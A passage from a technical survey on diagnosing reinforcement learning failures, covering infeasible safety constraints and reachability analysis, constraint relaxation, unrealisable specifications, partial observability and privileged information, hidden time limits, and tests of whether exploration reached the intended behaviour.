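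A failed run doesn't prove that the constraints are infeasible, because a better learner might have met them. In a deterministic environment, however, a single safe run is enough to show that its conditions are feasible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) uses this asymmetry in tasks where the only aim is to stay out of unsafe states, and where starting states and physical conditions vary between episodes. Its algorithm records the conditions that some policy has survived and trains a classifier to recognise similar ones. It then concentrates training on conditions that no policy has yet survived, and returns to solved ones where the current policy does badly.

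The methods compared in the main experiments used the same cost-only objective and the same learner, PPO, but differed in which conditions they trained on. The new algorithm made over 50% more of the difficult conditions safe than the best existing method. In one task, a hopping robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. The new algorithm used a third of its samples on the gap and learned to recover there, while a robot trained with an established method kept falling. An engineer with only the established method could have concluded that those starting positions could not be made safe.

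The experiments count a condition as feasible if any method survived it, so some excluded conditions may also be feasible. The method also assumes deterministic dynamics. If the dynamics are random, one safe run could be luck, and it takes about 3,000 runs without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Including impossible conditions in training can also make a sound learning algorithm perform badly. In an example from So and colleagues, a car trains against the worst weather an adversary can choose. If the adversary can pick a snowstorm and a speed at which no driver could keep control, every policy has the same worst case, so the car learns nothing, even about driving in good weather.

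### States from which safety is still possible

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost even when some starting states make a violation unavoidable, because low costs from other starting states can offset it. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. If it starts at that speed 30 metres from an obstacle, it hasn't crashed yet, but it will under any policy.

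Reachability analysis finds such states. Let h(s) be positive if state s violates a constraint, and zero or negative otherwise. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a state's safety value under a policy as the largest h that the policy will ever encounter from there. The best achievable safety value satisfies

Vₕ∗(s) = max{h(s), minₐ Vₕ∗(s′)},

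an equation they take from Fisac and colleagues (2019). The worst moment from now on is either the present one or the worst moment after the best available action. The states with Vₕ∗(s) ≤ 0 form the largest feasible set, from which at least one policy can stay safe forever.

Each policy also has its own feasible set, the states from which it stays safe. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses the same distinction between being safe now and staying safe under a given policy. Comparing a policy's feasible set with the largest one shows whether a violation comes from the task or the learning algorithm. If the braking car starts 30 metres away and crashes, the problem is the task, because it includes a start from which no policy can avoid a crash. A crash from 45 metres is a failure of the learning algorithm, provided the car can observe the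 obstacle.

The equation for Vₕ∗ is hard to learn from samples because repeated updates needn't converge. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor to fix this:

Vₕ(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), minₐ Vₕ(s′)}.

Discounting can make an infeasible state look feasible. Suppose h is −1 in safe states and 1 after a crash, and a crash is unavoidable in n steps. The discounted value is 2γⁿ − 1, which is negative at γ = 0.99 when n is 69 or more, so the state would count as feasible. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses 25 instead of 1 for violations, so at the same γ this error starts at 325 steps. The paper also estimates feasibility from recorded data separately from the policy, to avoid the instability of training both together.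 *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that keeps the exact boundary between feasible and infeasible states, and reports close agreement with conventional numerical solutions.

Other methods learn a policy and its feasible set together. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its algorithm's feasible set only grows with each iteration until it is as large as possible, and that the reward value function converges to the best achievable inside that set. Yu and colleagues maximise reward inside the largest feasible set and minimise the worst violation outside it. Their method recovers the whole set only if the starting states of the training episodes cover it.

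Ma and colleagues instead give every state its own penalty weight, which a neural network predicts. They prove that the weight tends to infinity in infeasible states. A weight of zero indicates a state well inside the feasible region, and a positive finite weight indicates a state on its boundary. In practice, someone has to choose the threshold above which a weight counts as infinite. The network can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to feasibility, because updating it for one state affects its predictions for others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this amplifies the usual oscillations.

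A learned map of feasible states has the same weakness as cost-only training, because its errors are also learning failures. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), methods for learning such maps need many samples and can forget what they learned earlier, so it is hard to guarantee safety with limited training. If the map marks a starting state as infeasible, the engineer should look for a physical reason, such as the stopping distance, before changing the task.

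### Relaxing the constraints and reading the price

When the constraints conflict, Ding and colleagues use the learner to propose which to loosen and by how much. The designer chooses a function that increases as the constraints are loosened, such as α(x₁² + x₂²), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts added to two budgets. The learner then maximises reward minus this function. At the solution, each constraint's penalty weight equals the rate at which the function increases as that constraint's budget grows. For the delivery robot, x₁ and x₂ are both 0.1 and both weights are 0.2α. The weights grew without limit under fixed budgets but are now finite.

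In one experiment by Ding and colleagues, a robot had to spend a minimum amount of time in each of two areas and as much of the rest as possible in a third. They deliberately began with requirements that the robot couldn't meet. A standard constrained algorithm produced a policy that never monitored the third area, the only one that earned reward. This looks just like an exploration failure. The version that could relax the requirements divided the robot's time among all three areas and earned more reward, but on an easier task, so the comparison doesn't show that it is a better optimiser.

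A non-zero relaxation doesn't prove that the constraints conflict. With a quadratic penalty, a tiny relaxation adds almost no penalty, so the learner will slightly loosen any constraint that limits its reward, even a feasible one. As α is raised, an exact solver's relaxation shrinks towards zero if the constraints are feasible, and levels off at the smallest amount that makes them compatible if they conflict. For the delivery robot, x₁ + x₂ can never fall below 0.2.

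When constraints conflict, treating them all alike may produce a compromise that nobody wants. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) trained a simulated car to imitate an expert driver while limiting its acceleration and requiring it to brake for pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears late, the car can't satisfy both constraints.

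| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Car with the acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Car with both constraints at equal priority | 14% |
| Car with pedestrian safety first | 0% |

The car with equal priorities broke both constraints, though less than the expert did. The car that put pedestrians first exceeded the acceleration limit only as much as necessary. This is one toy experiment in imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on a ranking of constraints that the original specification left out.

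### Explaining the conflict

Engineers who generate controllers automatically from logical specifications have faced this problem for longer. In reactive synthesis, a program searches for a system that satisfies a specification however its environment behaves. If no such system exists, the specification is unrealisable. It may still be satisfiable, meaning that a system could succeed if the environment cooperated. An unrealisable specification differs from the temporal-logic goals discussed earlier, which have a good policy that no learner is guaranteed to find.

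Suppose the charger robot must keep returning to the dock, must never force a door and must stay below its speed limit. The robot doesn't control the only door to the dock, so it can't satisfy the specification if somebody keeps that door shut. Keeping the door shut is a counterstrategy, which *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) defines as a winning strategy for the environment. The tools described in *Spectra* (2019) compute a counterstrategy and let an engineer play against it to see why every attempt fails. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses counterstrategies to suggest missing assumptions. Here the missing assumption would be that the door keeps opening from time to time.

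The same tools can compute an unrealisable core, a subset of the requirements that cannot be guaranteed together but could be if any one of them were removed. For the robot, the core contains the docking and door requirements but not the speed limit. A specification can have several cores, and repairing one leaves the others in place, so *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) gives an algorithm that finds them all.

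An engineer can find a core for a CMDP in much the same way, by removing one budget at a time from the full list and rerunning the linear programme. If the remaining budgets are still infeasible, the engineer leaves the removed budget out, and otherwise puts it back. The budgets left at the end conflict with one another, and loosening any other budget won't resolve that conflict. The engineer can shorten the search by first removing every budget that has a weight of zero in the certificate.

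## Giving the agent information it normally lacks

Even when a task has a policy that meets every constraint and earns full reward, an agent can still fail if it can't observe what that policy depends on. The charger robot has this problem because its two corridors look identical. A planner that works from the full state can't reveal this fault.

An engineer can test the observations by adding the true state, or a chosen part of it, to the agent's input and retraining with everything else unchanged. The added facts are called privileged information. If the robot docks reliably once it has its exact position, the written reward was good enough to produce docking, and the fault was in what the robot could observe or infer.

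### A T-maze with a cue at the start

The T-maze is a small, long-established test of memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends one version as a sanity check. The agent starts at one end of a corridor and must turn up or down at a junction at the other end. A cue visible only in the first square shows which turn is correct, and each is equally likely. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one −0.1.

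At the junction, the agent's current observation is the same in both cases. A policy that uses only this observation turns up with some probability p, so it chooses correctly with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. On average it earns ½ × 4 − ½ × 0.1 = 1.95. A policy that remembers the cue always chooses correctly and earns 4. A policy without memory also earns 4 if the cue is still visible at the junction.

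Retraining the agent separately with each of the current observation, the history and the true state distinguishes several faults. The table gives the success rates to expect if training goes well, except where the training itself is at fault.

| Fault | Current observation | History | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original policy had no memory | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The maze never shows the cue | 50% | 50% | 100% |
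| The policy has memory, but training doesn't teach it to keep the cue | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| The fault has nothing to do with information | 50% or less | 50% or less | 50% or less |

A missing cue is a fault in the specification, because no learner could make up for it. The other two information faults belong to the learning algorithm, provided that the designer allows policies with memory. Giving the agent the cue produces the same result whether the cue never appears or the network fails to retain it, so another test is needed to distinguish these two faults.

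### Keeping the comparison fair

Comparing an agent with one that sees the true state can set too high a standard. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with Battleship, in which the agent fires at hidden ships on a grid. In the hardest version, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. In an easier version it sees every past hit and miss, and in the easiest it also sees the ships. The ships cover 14 squares of the 10 × 10 board, so an agent that sees them needs only 14 shots. An agent that can't see them could not reliably match that, even with perfect memory. To find out whether an agent is failing to remember, the engineer should compare it with one that sees the full record of past shots.

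The choice of network can affect performance more than the missing information does. Tao and colleagues hid either the positions or the velocities of simulated robots' joints from a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. They compared it with a memoryless network that received both. More often than not, the recurrent network did better despite having less information. An engineer who adds the true state but also switches to a memoryless network might therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the observations weren't the problem.

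Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, measure the two effects separately. They built ten games, each in a fully observable and a partially observable version with the same image size and actions, and defined

Observability Gap = J(memory, full) − J(memory, partial),

Memory Bias = J(memory, full) − J(no memory, full),

where J is the return, the first entry is the type of agent and the second is the version of the game. Suppose that in the T-maze a memory agent succeeds 70% of the time with the cue at the start and 90% with the cue at the junction, while a memoryless agent with the cue at the junction always succeeds. The gap is 20 points and the bias is −10. Comparing only the 70% with the 100% would attribute all 30 points to the hidden cue, although the memory network costs 10 of them even when there is nothing to remember.

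Wang and colleagues found a negative bias for all the memory designs they tested. Two of the designs, GDN and MinGRU, had nearly equal returns on the partially observable games (0.469 and 0.471 out of 1). But GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller than MinGRU's and its bias was 0.091 more negative, so it was better at recovering the hidden state and worse in other respects. The gap and the bias also have different remedies. In their experiments, a larger memory state tended to reduce the gap, while too many memory layers worsened the bias.

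### Predicting the hidden variable

A supervised probe can show whether the missing fact was in the observations. The engineer records episodes with the hidden variable, then trains a separate network to predict that variable from the observations. In the T-maze, a probe that receives only the junction observation predicts the correct turn 50% of the time, while one that receives the whole history can reach 100%. If the maze never shows the cue, the probe with the whole history also stays at 50%. Training the probe on the agent's internal memory instead tests whether the agent kept the cue. If the agent kept it but still turns the wrong way, the problem is how the policy uses its memory.

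*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) calls the error rate of the best possible probe the decodability error. It is the average of 1 − maxₛ b(s), where b(s) is the probability of state s given everything observed so far. At the T-maze junction, it is zero if the cue appeared and one half if it didn't. Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the states of three simulated robots from camera images, and some error persisted, especially early in an episode. They caution that this error could come from the network or its training as well as from missing information, so a probe can prove that the information is present but not that it is absent.

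A probe can also fail because of the policy that collected its data. In RockSample, another task in Tao and colleagues' collection, a rover has to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. It can check a rock with a sensor that is right 75% of the time from the greatest distance and always right from the rock's own square. If the recorded agent never uses the sensor, no probe can tell good rocks from bad ones before the rover collects them, even though the task lets any agent check them first.

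### A hidden time limit

Designers often leave the time remaining in the episode out of the agent's observations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show how much this can matter with a task in which the agent can wait or jump once. Waiting earns 0 and jumping earns 1, but every step after the jump earns −1. If the episode lasts ten steps, the best plan is to jump on the last step for a return of 1, whereas jumping on the first gives 1 − 9 = −8. Without a clock, all the steps before the jump look alike, so the best available policy is never to jump. This failure comes from the observations, which the learning algorithm can't change.

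In another of their examples, the missing clock only confuses the learner. An agent on a grid has three steps to reach a reward of 50 in one corner or 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. With a clock, Q-learning finds the optimal policy, which is to head for the closest goal if there is time and otherwise stay put. Without one, the agent always sets off for the closest goal, even when it can't get there in time.

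The cause is bootstrapping, in which the learner estimates a state's value from the estimated value of the next state. In this grid, an agent without a clock does so on two moves out of three, because the last move ends the episode. For a cell that isn't next to a goal, the learned value becomes

v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γv(s′)) − ⅓,

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. At γ = 0.99, the cell next to the larger reward is worth 49, and the cells beyond it are worth about 31, 20 and 12. The last of these is four moves from a goal that the agent must reach in three. Pardo and colleagues point out that the optimal policy for this grid doesn't need a clock, since the agent's position already determines whether it should move. Adding the clock repairs the run, but on the definitions used here the fault was in the algorithm. An algorithm that learns from complete returns would avoid these false values without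 a clock, though it still couldn't solve the jumping task.

Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO with and without the remaining time on 19 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds for each. Adding this single number significantly improved performance and stability on several tasks. At γ = 0.99, agents without it often did as well at first but then levelled off, for instance on a two-legged walker and a humanoid. At γ = 1, their performance often collapsed.

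An engineer could easily mistake the effects of a missing clock for an unstable algorithm. The problem appears as the agent improves, because a balancing robot reaches the time limit often only if it can stay upright. In a toy driving task, agents without a clock also learned different poor strategies from different seeds. The severity depends on the discount factor γ, which people tend to treat as a hyperparameter. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps. At γ = 1, the same upright pose is worth 1,000 at the start and 1 at the end, but an agent without a clock has to give it one value. At γ = 0.99, the value starts at 100 and is still 63 with 100 steps left, so the conflict is mostly confined to the end of the episode.

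Some tasks have no real deadline, and the designer cuts episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience. In these tasks, the learner should treat a timeout as an interruption and keep bootstrapping from the last state. Adding a clock would be the wrong remedy. If the balancing robot could continue forever at γ = 0.99, its final pose would be worth 100, but a learner that treats the timeout as a true ending gives the last step a value of 1. With timeouts handled correctly, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of at most 300 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

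Handling timeouts incorrectly can also make a sound algorithm look sensitive to its settings. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which Q-learning on a grid got much worse as the replay buffer, its store of past experience, grew larger. Once they handled timeouts correctly, learning was much faster and the buffer's size had almost no effect. In their PPO experiments, they changed both the task and the learner, removing the part of the environment that turned timeouts into terminations and making PPO continue bootstrapping when an episode was cut short.

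### Extra information during training only

Some methods use privileged information during training but produce a policy that runs on ordinary observations. If that policy succeeds, those observations were sufficient and the earlier failure was a learning failure. Success doesn't show this if the policy also receives the true state as input.

One such method divides the learner into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value and is needed only in training. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the critic the full simulated state and the actor only camera images. This significantly improved performance on three simulated tasks, including one in which a robot arm picks up a block. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that each image showed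 virtually the whole workspace with nothing hidden. The critic's extra information must therefore have helped mainly by making learning easier. An engineer who had added the state to the actor's inputs could have seen a similar gain and wrongly concluded that the images lacked information the task required.

*Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) splits a driving task into "learning to see" and "learning to act", using imitation instead of reward. A privileged agent, which is given a map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, first learns to drive by copying a hand-written autopilot. It then teaches a student that has only a camera, its speed and a route command. On one benchmark, the student completed 100% of routes, compared with 20% for a student with the same inputs that copied the autopilot directly.

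The 20% result was thus a learning failure, but splitting the task wasn't enough to fix it, since the plain two-stage version succeeded only 16% of the time. Success rose to 64% when the teacher corrected the student in situations the student's own actions had led to, to 96% when the teacher instead demonstrated every possible command at each moment, and to 100% with both. Chen and colleagues also attribute part of the direct student's failure to its training data, which lacked examples of recovering from errors.

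Comparing the student with its teacher shows when seeing is the difficulty. These are success rates on a harder benchmark, in a town that the agents hadn't trained in:

| Conditions | Camera student | Agent with the map | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic, familiar weather | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No traffic, new weather | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense traffic, familiar weather | 51% | 46% | 60% |
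| Dense traffic, new weather | 39% | 45% | 59% |

On empty roads, new weather worsens only the student's driving, so the problem there is perception. In dense traffic, the agent with the map fails more than half the time, so better perception would probably help little. Even the autopilot that supplied the original demonstrations completes only about 60% of the dense-traffic routes.

Chen and colleagues also tried reconstructing the map from the camera image and driving from the reconstruction. The reconstructions were good on stored data, but slightly unfamiliar images caused errors, and the car completed only 32% of routes in new conditions. More varied training data raised this to 62%. Accurate predictions on recorded episodes therefore don't guarantee that a policy can use the predictions it gets while driving.

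### Teachers that students cannot copy

A student that fails to match a privileged teacher may still have adequate observations. According to *RAIL* (2026), a student can match its teacher exactly if the teacher's action depends only on what the student observes. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that otherwise, for each observation, the student learns the mean of the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that produce that observation. They call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap.

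In one example, an agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code. The code never changes, but the agent has to discover it by trial and error. One of the other three doors, chosen at random each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the remaining two give −2.

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Teacher that knows the winning door | 2 |
| Best policy without that knowledge | 1 |
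| Student that imitates the teacher | −0.67 |

The student picks at random among the last three doors because the teacher never uses the first. The missing information accounts for only 1 of the 2.67 shortfall. The other 1.67 comes from imitating this teacher, though an engineer might attribute that to the missing information too.

A privileged teacher also never demonstrates how to find the information it was given. If the cue in the T-maze were in a side room, a teacher that already knew the answer would walk past the room, and its student would never see the cue. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) identifies this missing exploration as a source of the imitation gap. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalises the teacher for actions that differ from the student's.

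An engineer should therefore also train the student on reward alone before attributing a failure to the observations. On their three camera-based robots, Song and colleagues compared this approach with copying a privileged expert. Copying became less competitive as they added random noise to the motors. Their theoretical analysis is consistent with this result. Copying can match reinforcement learning when the dynamics are deterministic, but random dynamics can leave an error that no amount of imitation removes.

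### Misleading recoveries and null results

An agent may recover when only its inputs change, even if no information was missing, because an exact position is much easier to learn from than thousands of pixels that imply it. One control is to add a fact that the agent could already work out from its current observation. If that helps as much as the supposedly hidden fact, the difficulty is in extracting information.

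*VisGym* (2026) reports such a comparison for models that handle both images and text. On four puzzle and maze tasks, the environment normally supplied text messages about illegal moves, such as walking into a wall. Every model's average score fell without these messages, although the images still showed whether a move had worked. The experiment involved no retraining, which might have taught the models to read the images.

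Privileged information for language agents often includes more than the agent could have observed. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses records of a stronger model's successful actions. Success with these records is little evidence of whether the agent's observations were adequate, because the records also remove much of the need to explore. More help can also be harmful. *PG-SFT* (2026) cites studies in which privileged teachers biased the student's solutions or suppressed its self-correction.

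If the added information makes no difference, the engineer may have supplied the wrong variable. For example, telling the T-maze agent exactly how far along the corridor it is leaves its success rate at 50%. Supplying the "full state" may not help either if that state is missing a variable. Tao and colleagues describe joint positions and velocities as the full state of a simulated robot, but under a time limit the state also includes the time remaining. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) proposes ways to measure how much a candidate signal would improve the critic's value estimates, which could help an engineer choose what to supply.

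Real effects can also be too small to detect. *Athena-WBC* (2026) varied the privileged inputs of a teacher policy for humanoid robots while keeping the student's inputs fixed. The richer inputs raised success on one set of motions from 95.31% to 96.20%, but not every measure improved. *Acrobotics* (2025) instead removed inputs from a four-legged robot's policy, replacing one at a time with zeros and retraining. Removing foot-contact sensing had a statistically significant effect. *Acrobotics* counts a score inside the original policy's 90% prediction interval as no significant change, but notes that a score in the lower part of the interval may still reflect a real loss.

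A genuine null result is useful because it suggests that the cause lies somewhere other than the observations. *Where It Breaks* (2026), a study of an agent that plays Pac-Man, began with mazes described in text, so the agent did not have to interpret images. The untrained model still cleared none of the mazes at the hardest level from the normal starting position. Better vision could not have fixed that, and a learner that never clears a maze has no success to reinforce.

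## Testing whether exploration reached the intended behaviour

An agent can only learn to repeat behaviour that occurred during training. Before changing the reward or the learning algorithm, an engineer can search the training data for the intended behaviour and check its return. For the charger robot, this means finding the episodes that ended at the dock and comparing their returns with the final policy's.

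| Training data | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Docking never or hardly ever happened | Exploration |
| Docking happened and earned more than the learned policy does | Optimisation |
| Docking happened and earned less than the learned policy does | Reward, or another part of the specification such as the discount factor |

For this search, the engineer has to set up logging of the task metric and the return before training begins, because PPO discards its experience after a few updates and DQN stores single steps without tracking each episode's return.

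Ten thousand episodes without a docking put the probability of docking below about 0.03% per episode, by the same arithmetic as for crash-free runs. A robot that can't line up with the dock would produce the same record, but one successful docking under manual control rules out that explanation. In the grid with the +5 pit, every training episode ended in a pit, so searching the episodes for the intended behaviour would have pointed to exploration as the problem without the need to run a planner.

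A low return for the intended behaviour is weaker evidence of a faulty reward, because early successes tend to be clumsy. With a reward of 1 for docking and γ = 0.99, a robot that reaches the dock by chance after 300 steps gets a discounted return of 0.05, while one that goes directly in 15 steps gets 0.86. The engineer should therefore look at the best recorded dockings before concluding that the reward is at fault.

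### Twenty correct moves in a row

Random exploration can miss a behaviour even in a tiny environment. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduces bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic experiments for learning algorithms. Its Deep Sea experiment tests exploration in isolation.

The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right. Each move to the right reduces the total reward by 0.01/N, and moving right at every step adds a reward of 1. The best policy therefore earns 0.99, and always moving left earns 0. The action that moves the agent right is chosen randomly for each cell and stays fixed throughout training, so the agent can't succeed by learning to repeat one action.

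A single wrong move loses the prize, so an agent that acts at random wins with probability 2⁻ᴺ.

| Grid size N | Chance of success per episode | Expected successes in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0095 |
| 50 | 1 in 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.000000000009 |

Until its first success, the learner finds only that moving right is penalised, so it learns to go left, which makes success even less likely. The optimal policy is already the intended one, and even without the penalty, random actions would need about a million episodes to succeed at N = 20. An engineer who watched the learner keep to the left edge might mistakenly blame the penalty.

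Osband and colleagues ran two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, alongside Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for efficient exploration. They ran all three for 10,000 episodes on grids of size 10 to 50, and only Bootstrapped DQN coped with the large grids. All three faced the same reward, so the difference came from the learners. Engineers can run their own learner on Deep Sea to see at what grid size it stops finding the prize, although success there doesn't guarantee good exploration on another task.

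Such tasks require the agent to choose actions for what they will allow it to learn many steps later, which *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls "deep exploration". The paper contrasts this with dithering, or adding random variation to the agent's actions, which it describes as the most widely used exploration method.

### Covering the environment before choosing a reward

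Searching the training data can't always separate bad exploration from a bad reward, because the reward influences where the agent explores. If the charger robot's reward drew it away from the dock early in training, the data would contain few dockings and the engineer might blame exploration alone.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by exploring before anyone supplies a reward. Their method assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and works as follows:

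1. For each state s and each step h of the episode, create a temporary reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a standard learner on that reward, so that it finds ways of reaching s at step h. Keep the policies it tries, but make them choose at random on arrival, so that they try every action there.
3. Pick policies at random from the whole collection and record an episode with each.
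4. Estimate the probability of each transition by counting how often it occurred in the recorded episodes.
5. Take the designer's reward and run a planner, such as value iteration, on the estimated transitions.

Some states are almost unreachable whatever the agent does. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if at least one policy reaches it then with probability δ or more. The rest have little effect on the return from the start, so the method can ignore them. For every significant state, the recorded data satisfy with high probability

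max over a and π of Pₕ(s, a under π) / μₕ(s, a) ≤ 2SAH,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. The numerator is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at step h, and μₕ(s, a) is the probability that a recorded episode includes the same event. This is what coverage means here: no policy can do something in a significant state much more often than the data contain it.

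In Deep Sea with N = 20, the row is the same as the step, so the states to count are the 20 columns. With two actions and 20 steps, the ratio is at most 1,600. The final move to the prize must appear on average at least once in every 1,600 recorded episodes, whereas random actions would produce it once in a million. The 1-in-1,600 rate applies to episodes recorded in step 3, after the agent has learned its exploration policies.

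To find policies within ε of the optimum, Jin and colleagues prove that the number of exploration episodes needed is at most

c[H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε],

where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The same data then serve for any number of rewards, even if the designer chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. They also prove that any method with this guarantee needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. A learner that knows its reward in advance needs about S times fewer, so covering everything has a price.

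The upper bound is too large to use as an episode budget. For Deep Sea with N = 20 and ε = 0.1, the first term is about 2.6 × 10¹¹ even without c and ι, far more than the million episodes that random actions need. The bound is still useful because it grows as a power of N, while the time for random exploration doubles with every extra step. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes later algorithms whose bounds depend much less on episode length, and *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach beyond tables of states.

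Suppose the data cover the warehouse well and the planner, given the written reward, still parks the robot beside the charger. Poor exploration can't explain this, so the fault is in the reward or another part of the specification. To confirm that the data were adequate, the engineer can plan again with a reward of 1 for docking and 0 otherwise, and check that the new plan docks. Because the planned policy is only near-optimal, this test can't locate the fault when the good and bad behaviours earn almost the same return.

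### Relabelling the same data

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, apply a similar procedure to simulated robots, which have too many states to list. In their framework, ExORL, an exploration algorithm first collects data without the task reward, usually for a million steps. A program then computes the task reward for every recorded step. Finally, an offline learning algorithm, which can't collect more data, trains a policy on the recorded steps and their rewards.

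They tried nine exploration methods and five offline algorithms. With a two-legged walker, one exploratory dataset was enough to nearly solve standing and walking, but running stayed further from the optimum. They also built a dataset from the experience of an agent trained only to stand. Across standing, walking, running and flipping, policies trained on the exploratory data performed 106% better on average than policies trained on the standing agent's data.

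This comparison matters when testing a corrected reward on data from a failed run. The old reward shaped those data, so they may lack the behaviour that the new reward favours. Collecting some exploratory episodes can help. On tasks other than the one that produced the original data, one algorithm performed nearly as well when exploratory data replaced a quarter of the original data as it did with exploratory data alone.

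A bad policy from ExORL doesn't necessarily mean the reward is bad, because the data may have poor coverage or the learning may have failed. When a simulated cheetah was trained to run, its performance stayed well short of optimal, which Yarats and colleagues attribute to too little exploration of high-reward states. With a robot arm, random actions produced better data than all eight purpose-built exploration methods, which took the arm outside its workspace.

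The choice of offline algorithm also made a large difference. TD3 usually outperformed three algorithms designed for fixed datasets, though it wasn't designed for them itself. Imitating the recorded actions failed on exploratory data because most of those actions weren't aimed at the task. An engineer who tried only imitation could have wrongly blamed the reward. Trying several algorithms and including a reward known to work on the same data can help avoid this mistake.

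### Comparing the policy with its own best episodes

If well-paid behaviour does appear in the training data, the remaining question is how much of it the policy learned. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, measures this with an "experience optimal policy". In a deterministic environment, this policy simply replays the sequence of actions that earned the highest return during training. If V(best) is its return, the shortfall of the learned policy splits into two parts:

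V(optimal) − V(learned) = [V(optimal) − V(best)] + [V(best) − V(learned)].

The first bracket is the return that exploration never found, and the second is the return that training found but the policy didn't learn to achieve. Berseth calls the second "practical sub-optimality". In the grid with the +5 pit, the optimal return is 6.38, and both the best episodes and the learned policy earned about 4.00, so the second bracket is zero and the whole shortfall comes from exploration. V(optimal) is usually unknown, but the second bracket can be calculated without it.

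Replaying actions doesn't work well when the environment is random, so Berseth also uses two softer estimates of V(best). One is the average return of the top 5% of all training episodes, and the other is the average return of the top 5% of recent episodes. The first is a demanding standard because the learner may no longer have access to its best experience. The second is fairer, and Berseth highlights it in a short online summary because DQN still has the recent experience and would be expected to learn from it.

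To compare games with different scoring systems, Berseth divides the gap by the distance between the best experience and the initial policy, then averages over tasks:

normalised gap = average of [V(best) − V(learned)] / [V(best) − V(initial)].

If the initial policy scores 10, the learned policy 42 and the best episodes 110, the gap is 68/100 = 0.68.

Berseth trained PPO and DQN with four random seeds on tasks including Atari games, the simplified MinAtar games, the survival game Craftax and simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, PPO's policy did about as well as its best episodes. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for being hard to explore, the average return stayed near zero even though training repeatedly produced much better episodes. Poor exploration alone doesn't explain this failure, because the agent had useful experience that it didn't use.

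On five Atari games chosen to represent the full set, the normalised gap was 0.68, so the policies had made about a third of the progress seen in their best episodes. Overall, the paper reports that the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy. In many environments, the gap didn't shrink with more training.

Better exploration alone may therefore bring little improvement. Berseth added RND, a bonus reward for visiting unfamiliar states, and found that it raised returns but also widened the gap. An engineer who looked only at the average return could underestimate how much the bonus had improved exploration. Larger networks also widened the gap on two Atari games and on HalfCheetah, where Berseth tried networks with 4 to 256 layers.

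The measure can also rank algorithms differently than average return does. DQN earned higher average returns than PPO on the five Atari games, but PPO had a smaller gap relative to its recent best episodes. Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more than DQN.

### Do lucky episodes inflate the gap?

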